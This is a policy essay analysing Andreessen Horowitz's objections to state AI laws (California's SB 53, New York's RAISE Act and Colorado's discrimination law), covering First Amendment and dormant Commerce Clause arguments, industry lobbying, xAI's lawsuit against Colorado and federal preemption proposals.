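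SB 53 and the final RAISE use compute to decide which companies are covered and revenue to decide which of those have heavier duties. This answers much of Perault's complaint that compute thresholds become outdated, because a small company whose model eventually crosses 10^26 operations would still be exempt from the safety framework requirement. The final New York text also defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model, which suggests that a startup fine-tuning somebody else's model need not add the original developer's operations to its own.

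Updating the number will remain slow in California. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

### AI Model Facts and the First Amendment

Perault's other proposal, in *AI Model Facts*, would require the covered companies to publish a brief fact sheet for each new model. The sheet could give the model's release date, the date on which its training data ends, the languages it supports, the location of the company's headquarters and links to its terms of service. It might also include scores on well-established benchmarks if they were cheap to produce. Developers would have to correct important errors in the sheet when they learned of them. Axios reported in April 2025 that a16z was pitching the proposal to policymakers around the country.

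The duty would apply to developers of base models but not to startups that fine-tune them. It would have no size threshold, because Perault thinks a company of any size could comply. In this respect he would regulate more companies than SB 53 does, though he would require far less of them.

Perault chose such plain facts partly for legal reasons. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Courts are most willing to uphold mandatory commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. Perault argues that a forecast of safety risks is an opinion, and that a state that requires one makes the company "express a view" on a disputed political subject.

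Perault relies on two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it blocked a law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. He notes that the *NetChoice* court applied the First Amendment even to reports that only the government would see, so keeping an AI company's risk assessments confidential would not necessarily make a requirement to produce them constitutional.

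The precedents are a real threat to these laws, but both concerned how companies judge other people's speech, including contested categories such as hate speech, while a safety framework under SB 53 describes what a company does about its own product. Whether a developer tested a model for help with biological weapons, and what the test found, are largely questions of fact. A company can also set its own danger thresholds, so the state does not dictate its opinion. American law already requires public companies to tell investors about material risks to their business, which also involves predictions. The Ninth Circuit's rulings do not bind federal courts in New York.

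Perault's argument is stronger against requiring a company to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because experts disagree and any estimate would be partly opinion. Federal lawyers may test his argument. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* says the federal government could challenge RAISE's disclosure and framework requirements as compelled speech.

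Perault would leave anything beyond the fact sheet to voluntary competition, and cites Anthropic's published safety policy as an example of what companies will do unprompted. New York's legislators accepted in their findings for the final law that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but said not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information. Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the Assembly, told Transformer that companies had broken the spirit of promises they made to the White House in 2023 by skipping safety checks and releasing models without public safety cards.

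The final New York law comes close to Perault's model for smaller frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a new model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, along with a website and a means of contact. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A company can put all this in the system card it may already publish, which weakens the complaint about cost. But Perault wanted facts of this kind to replace risk assessments, and the law requires both from the largest developers.

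### Who moved the final laws

New York moved clearly toward Perault's position on coverage. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the rewrite replaced the $100 million training-cost test for large developers with SB 53's revenue test. Both states' laws still include the 10^26 compute threshold, which he also opposed. His essay with Appenzeller appeared four months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it could have influenced California's choice of a revenue test, but nothing on the public record shows that it did. New York's immediate source was California's law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models.

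The firm was also paying for lobbying in New York. American Innovators Network, a lobbying group it backs, sent legislators a memo against RAISE in June 2025, according to City & State New York (2025). Transformer found that the group signed lobbying contracts in 2025 worth more than $250,000 for work in Albany and across the state. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising after the start of June, including almost $60,000 on Google advertisements against RAISE that appeared over six million times. Some of the remaining money went on other New York bills. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and another investor, Y Combinator, were backing a push for a veto.

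Hochul did not veto the bill, so the campaign failed in its stated aim, though it may have helped to weaken the text. In American Innovators Network's *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, Vanessa Day thanked the governor for amendments "that recognize the unique needs of Little Tech", while repeating her worry about a patchwork of state laws. Her thanks show that the group liked the amendments, but are weaker evidence that the group caused them. Bores said that some Californian venture capital groups, which he did not name, declined to exchange detailed edits with him while he was drafting the bill and later spent money trying to kill it.

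Election spending came late in the process. Leading the Future, a political group a16z helped fund, spent about $8 million against Bores when he ran for Congress, according to CNBC. Its affiliate Think Big spent $118,350 in the week before Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* described the advertising campaign. Soon after the advertisements began, Transformer reported that Hochul was considering a weaker bill. The timing suggests a link, but most of the $8 million was probably spent later, and a governor does not normally settle her position on a bill within days of an advertising campaign. Leading the Future now says it supports RAISE as enacted.

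Hochul had other reasons to change the bill. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include much larger technology companies, had also asked for a veto. California had already enacted a law she could copy, and the biggest developers had accepted it. On 11 December 2025, eight days before she signed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome.

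## Colorado's discrimination law and the limits of state power

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan, not catastrophic risks. Perault says discrimination is one of the harms states should police, so the law is a harder test of his position than SB 53 or RAISE.

The law applied to "high-risk" systems, those that make a consequential decision about a person or are a substantial factor in one. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) lists eight fields for these decisions: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system results in unlawful differences in how a protected group is treated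 or affected.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the steps that would have counted as reasonable care. A developer had to give deployers the information they needed to assess the system, publish a summary of how it managed the risk of discrimination, and warn the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that the system had probably discriminated. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and review the system every year. It also had to tell people when the system was helping to make a decision about them, let them correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, let them appeal to a human. A company that took these steps was presumed to have used reasonable care, although the attorney general, who alone could enforce the law, could rebut that presumption.

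### Whether existing law is enough

Perault objects that discrimination is already illegal. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, he wrote in February 2025 that states should enforce the civil-rights laws they have. He pointed to advice from California's attorney general that existing law can protect people from misuse of AI. On this view, an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether or not it uses software, and the state should sue the employer.

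Discrimination by a hiring tool is hard to prove. A rejected applicant sees one decision and may not know that software played any part in it. Showing that the tool disfavours older people requires comparing its results across many applicants, and the employer and its supplier hold that data. More investigators would help, as Perault suggests, but they need a reason to open a case, which Colorado's notices, assessments and reports to the attorney general would have given them. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, counts the impact assessments among the law's "important safety and testing requirements".

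Perault's doubts about paperwork still have some merit for Colorado's law, because companies would have assessed their own products and gained a legal advantage by completing the steps. The law never took effect, so nobody knows how much discrimination the assessments would have uncovered.

Much of the law governed uses, which Perault says states may regulate. Deployers had duties only when they used a system to make important decisions about people. Developers' duties were closer to what he opposes, but legislators had narrowed them. As introduced, the bill would have made developers of general-purpose models document their training data and design choices, according to the Colorado General Assembly. The official summary of the enacted law lists no such duty. A late House version also limited the developer's duty of care to risks from the system's "intended and contracted uses". Perault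 and Ramaswamy mainly objected to the procedures the law imposed, and presumably would have done so even if it had applied only to deployers.

Perault and Ramaswamy made the same complaint at greater length about California's AB 1018, which would have required developers to evaluate whether their systems were likely to have unequal effects on protected groups, submit to outside audits and name an employee to oversee compliance. They cite a legislative estimate that the bill could cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that is weak evidence of the cost to startups. The bill's author held it over in September 2025, before a final vote in the state Senate.

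Perault and Ramaswamy also claim that neither AB 1018 nor Colorado's law had a provision limiting it to activity in the state. This is misleading about Colorado's law, which protected "consumers", defined as Colorado residents, and covered only developers and deployers "doing business in this state". A Texas company that sold hiring software in Denver would have had to document testing it did in Texas, but a company that did no business in Colorado had no duties under the law.

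### The dormant Commerce Clause

Perault and Ramaswamy think many of these laws may be unconstitutional because of their geographic reach. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts infer from this power a limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, on state laws that burden such trade, even where Congress has not acted.

The doctrine stops a state from favouring its own businesses over outsiders, which AI bills rarely do. It also stops a state from placing burdens on interstate trade that are clearly excessive relative to the local benefits, a test called Pike balancing after a 1970 Supreme Court case. Finally, it restricts a state's control over conduct wholly outside its borders, though judges disagree about how much of that rule survives.

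Paul Mezzina, one of three appellate lawyers Perault interviewed for a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, cited Iowa's ban on 65-foot trailers as an example of a law that failed Pike balancing. These trailers were standard in the rest of the Midwest, so trucking companies had to avoid Iowa or move their loads to smaller trucks. Iowa said the ban made its roads safer, but the Supreme Court did not believe it and struck the law down.

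Perault relies mainly on Pike balancing. In an earlier a16z conversation, he asked Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who had criticised RAISE, how a rule against regulating other states could work in practice, since almost anything a state does now affects commerce elsewhere. Frazier answered that people outside California cannot vote for or against Newsom, yet they would have to live with his decisions about AI.

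### The pork case

The leading recent decision is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was. Producers from other states sued and lost. The opinion that rejected their claim of excessive burden stressed that they could choose to convert all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and that they could pass at least some of the cost on to customers.

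Perault and Ramaswamy argue that open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download and modify, have no such choices. They can't leave a state, because they can't stop people there from using the model. A separate disclosure for New York wouldn't satisfy the law, because a safety protocol has to describe how the company handles the model as a whole. They also can't raise the price of a model they give away.

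RAISE as first passed applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". If a developer in Texas published a model and another company built it into a service for New Yorkers, the model would be operating in New York. The law might then reach the Texas developer, even if it had never done business in New York and its licence forbade use there. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that this would be a strange result.

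However, it would affect few of the startups they worry about, because both versions of RAISE put their heaviest duties only on large developers. A large company that publishes open models, such as Meta, is a more likely defendant than a startup.

### How courts might answer

*Ross* narrowed the doctrine, though how far is unclear. Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority found the burden on pork producers too small to matter. Mezzina told Perault that only four justices thought producers could avoid the burden by changing how they did business, and that five disagreed. Lower courts may still have to follow the view of those four under the rules for reading split decisions. The four dissenting justices would have sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the producers had a valid claim. Perault and Ramaswamy incorrectly say that the dissenters would have invalidated California's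 law.

*Ross* established that a state law is not invalid merely because it has practical effects elsewhere. The California law in that case regulated pork sales inside California. Mezzina thinks it would be different if California had made it illegal to raise pigs cruelly in Iowa whenever the pork later reached California, and he says the courts have not settled that question. RAISE resembles this hypothetical law in that it told developers what to do before release, wherever they worked, but it covered only models with some connection to New York.

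One recent decision supports Perault and Ramaswamy. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Minnesota law that controlled what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers in other states for drugs that eventually reached Minnesotans. But that case concerned prices, which an AI safety law does not set. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on Perault's panel, said *Ross* suggested that laws tying prices in one state to those in another may be the only kind that are automatically invalid.

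A court could also avoid the problem by reading a law narrowly. Kedem said judges might interpret a broadly worded statute to cover only products sold or used within the state. That reading would protect the Texas developer in the example and leave RAISE in force against companies that offer their models to New Yorkers. Companies that run their models on their own servers can also block users by location, but those that have released a model for download cannot. Mezzina described a similar case in which CNN challenged a California law requiring captions on its online videos. California answered that CNN could detect Californian visitors and show the captions only to them.

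It is harder to say whether open release deserves special protection. Under *Ross*, a company cannot object to a law merely because it disrupts how the company prefers to operate, and publishing a model openly is a choice. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that the Biden and Trump administrations both supported open models, and that New York could end free access to AI for every American. Official support shows that open models are valuable, but it doesn't give them constitutional protection. The warning about free access would matter more with evidence that a safety protocol costs enough to make a large developer start charging.

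Perault's case is no easier to make when a court weighs a law's burdens against its benefits. William Jay, the third lawyer, told him that filing disclosures "may not seem like a very large burden" and that a disclosure requirement might survive a simple weighing. Jay worried instead that a company might need permission from New York or California before it could release a model anywhere. States say these laws reduce the risk of mass deaths. A judge who doubts that the laws will work very well could still decline to find their burdens "clearly excessive".

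The constitutional argument is therefore strongest for a developer that has no dealings with the state and no control over who uses its model. It is much weaker as a reason to strike down RAISE or SB 53 altogether.

### The evidence that courts lack

In April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault conceded in *The Evidence Gap* that judges who apply Pike balancing "almost never have the data to do this well". The Supreme Court has never explained how to measure a burden or compare it with a benefit. Ramaswamy and Perault ask whether a law that costs $3 for each $1 of benefit is clearly excessive, or only one that costs $4, and how a judge should compare economic fragmentation with better cybersecurity.

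The concession weakens their earlier essay's claim that many state AI laws impose costs that "far outweigh local benefits", because that claim is a prediction if nobody has the data. A lack of data also tends to help the state, because the challenger has to show that the burden is clearly excessive. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that costly laws may survive for this reason, though they think courts might also strike down good laws that lack a supporting record.

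They propose that each state AI bill include a statement of its expected costs and benefits and the alternatives that legislators rejected. After enactment, a government office would report every six to twelve months on whether those estimates were accurate. Companies could report compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department. The White House office that reviews federal regulations would analyse state laws that the US attorney general or commerce secretary had identified as potentially too burdensome. State attorneys general would tell courts how their own state's law helped their residents or how another state's law harmed them. Judges would receive training in cost-benefit analysis.

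Most of this would be useful whichever side it helped, and regular reviews could show whether SB 53's duties prevent anything. But some of the data would be skewed, because companies that report their own costs anonymously have a reason to exaggerate them, and the federal reviews would examine only laws that officials already suspected. Ramaswamy and Perault would let the enacting state's attorney general present the law's benefits to the court, which would partly correct the imbalance.

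### How Colorado's law ended

Polis had reservations about Colorado's law when he signed it, and he spent the next two years trying to change it. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators could not agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they did little more than postpone the law to 30 June 2026. StateScoop reported that a working group set up by Polis produced a new draft in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), the draft would have made developers liable for discriminatory results when a deployer used their tools as designed, and deployers liable when they altered or misused them. That is closer to the liability for harmful results that Perault favours.

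On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague and denied equal protection. It also argued that Colorado was regulating companies outside the state and burdening interstate commerce, an argument Perault and Ramaswamy had outlined seven months earlier. Most of the rhetoric was about speech, though. In its complaint xAI (2026) called the law an effort to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems.

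The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, the first time the federal government had intervened against a state AI law. It relied on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, and did not adopt the Commerce Clause claim. The department objected that the law pushed companies to adjust their systems by race and sex, while exempting efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

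Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of all the parties and without assessing the law's merits. The order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The attorney general may not act on violations that occur before a cut-off date, 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final rules.

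The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, according to LawFuel, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, explain that it drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. Developers must still give deployers documentation about a system's uses, training data and limitations. Deployers must tell people when they use such a system and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days. People can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, where that is commercially reasonable. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $20,000.

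Perault got much of what he wanted, because Colorado will now rely on its existing civil-rights laws to punish discrimination. But the paperwork remains, since the new law consists largely of notice and record-keeping requirements. It also drops the testing that might have revealed bias. Levi and Ghaemmaghami think Colorado was probably responding to xAI's lawsuit and to pressure from industry and the Trump administration. Polis had wanted changes long before the lawsuit, and no public evidence shows that Perault's essay affected the outcome.

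No court has ruled on any of xAI's claims, including its Commerce Clause claim. The docket, as updated on 16 November 2026, shows no activity since the April order except a lawyer's withdrawal in October. EPIC thinks the repeal may have made some or all of the claims moot, and xAI may need to amend its complaint to challenge the new law. That law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its rules were still proposals in late October, when business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Weiser's successor, Colorado secretary of state Jena Griswold, will take over the case after winning the November election for attorney general, which Law360 reported in *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*.

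### Federal preemption

Perault would rather have Congress settle the matter through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. He has said that a16z supported the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress debated in 2025. Forty state attorneys general opposed that proposal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so the administration still needs to win in court or persuade Congress. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the administration made another proposal aimed at state AI laws in July 2026, which still singled out Colorado's original law two months after its repeal.

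Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* described in June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The draft would probably block much of SB 53 and RAISE. But it would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and Perault has said he would strongly oppose a federal law modelled on SB 53. Congress had not displaced the state laws by the November 2026 elections. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
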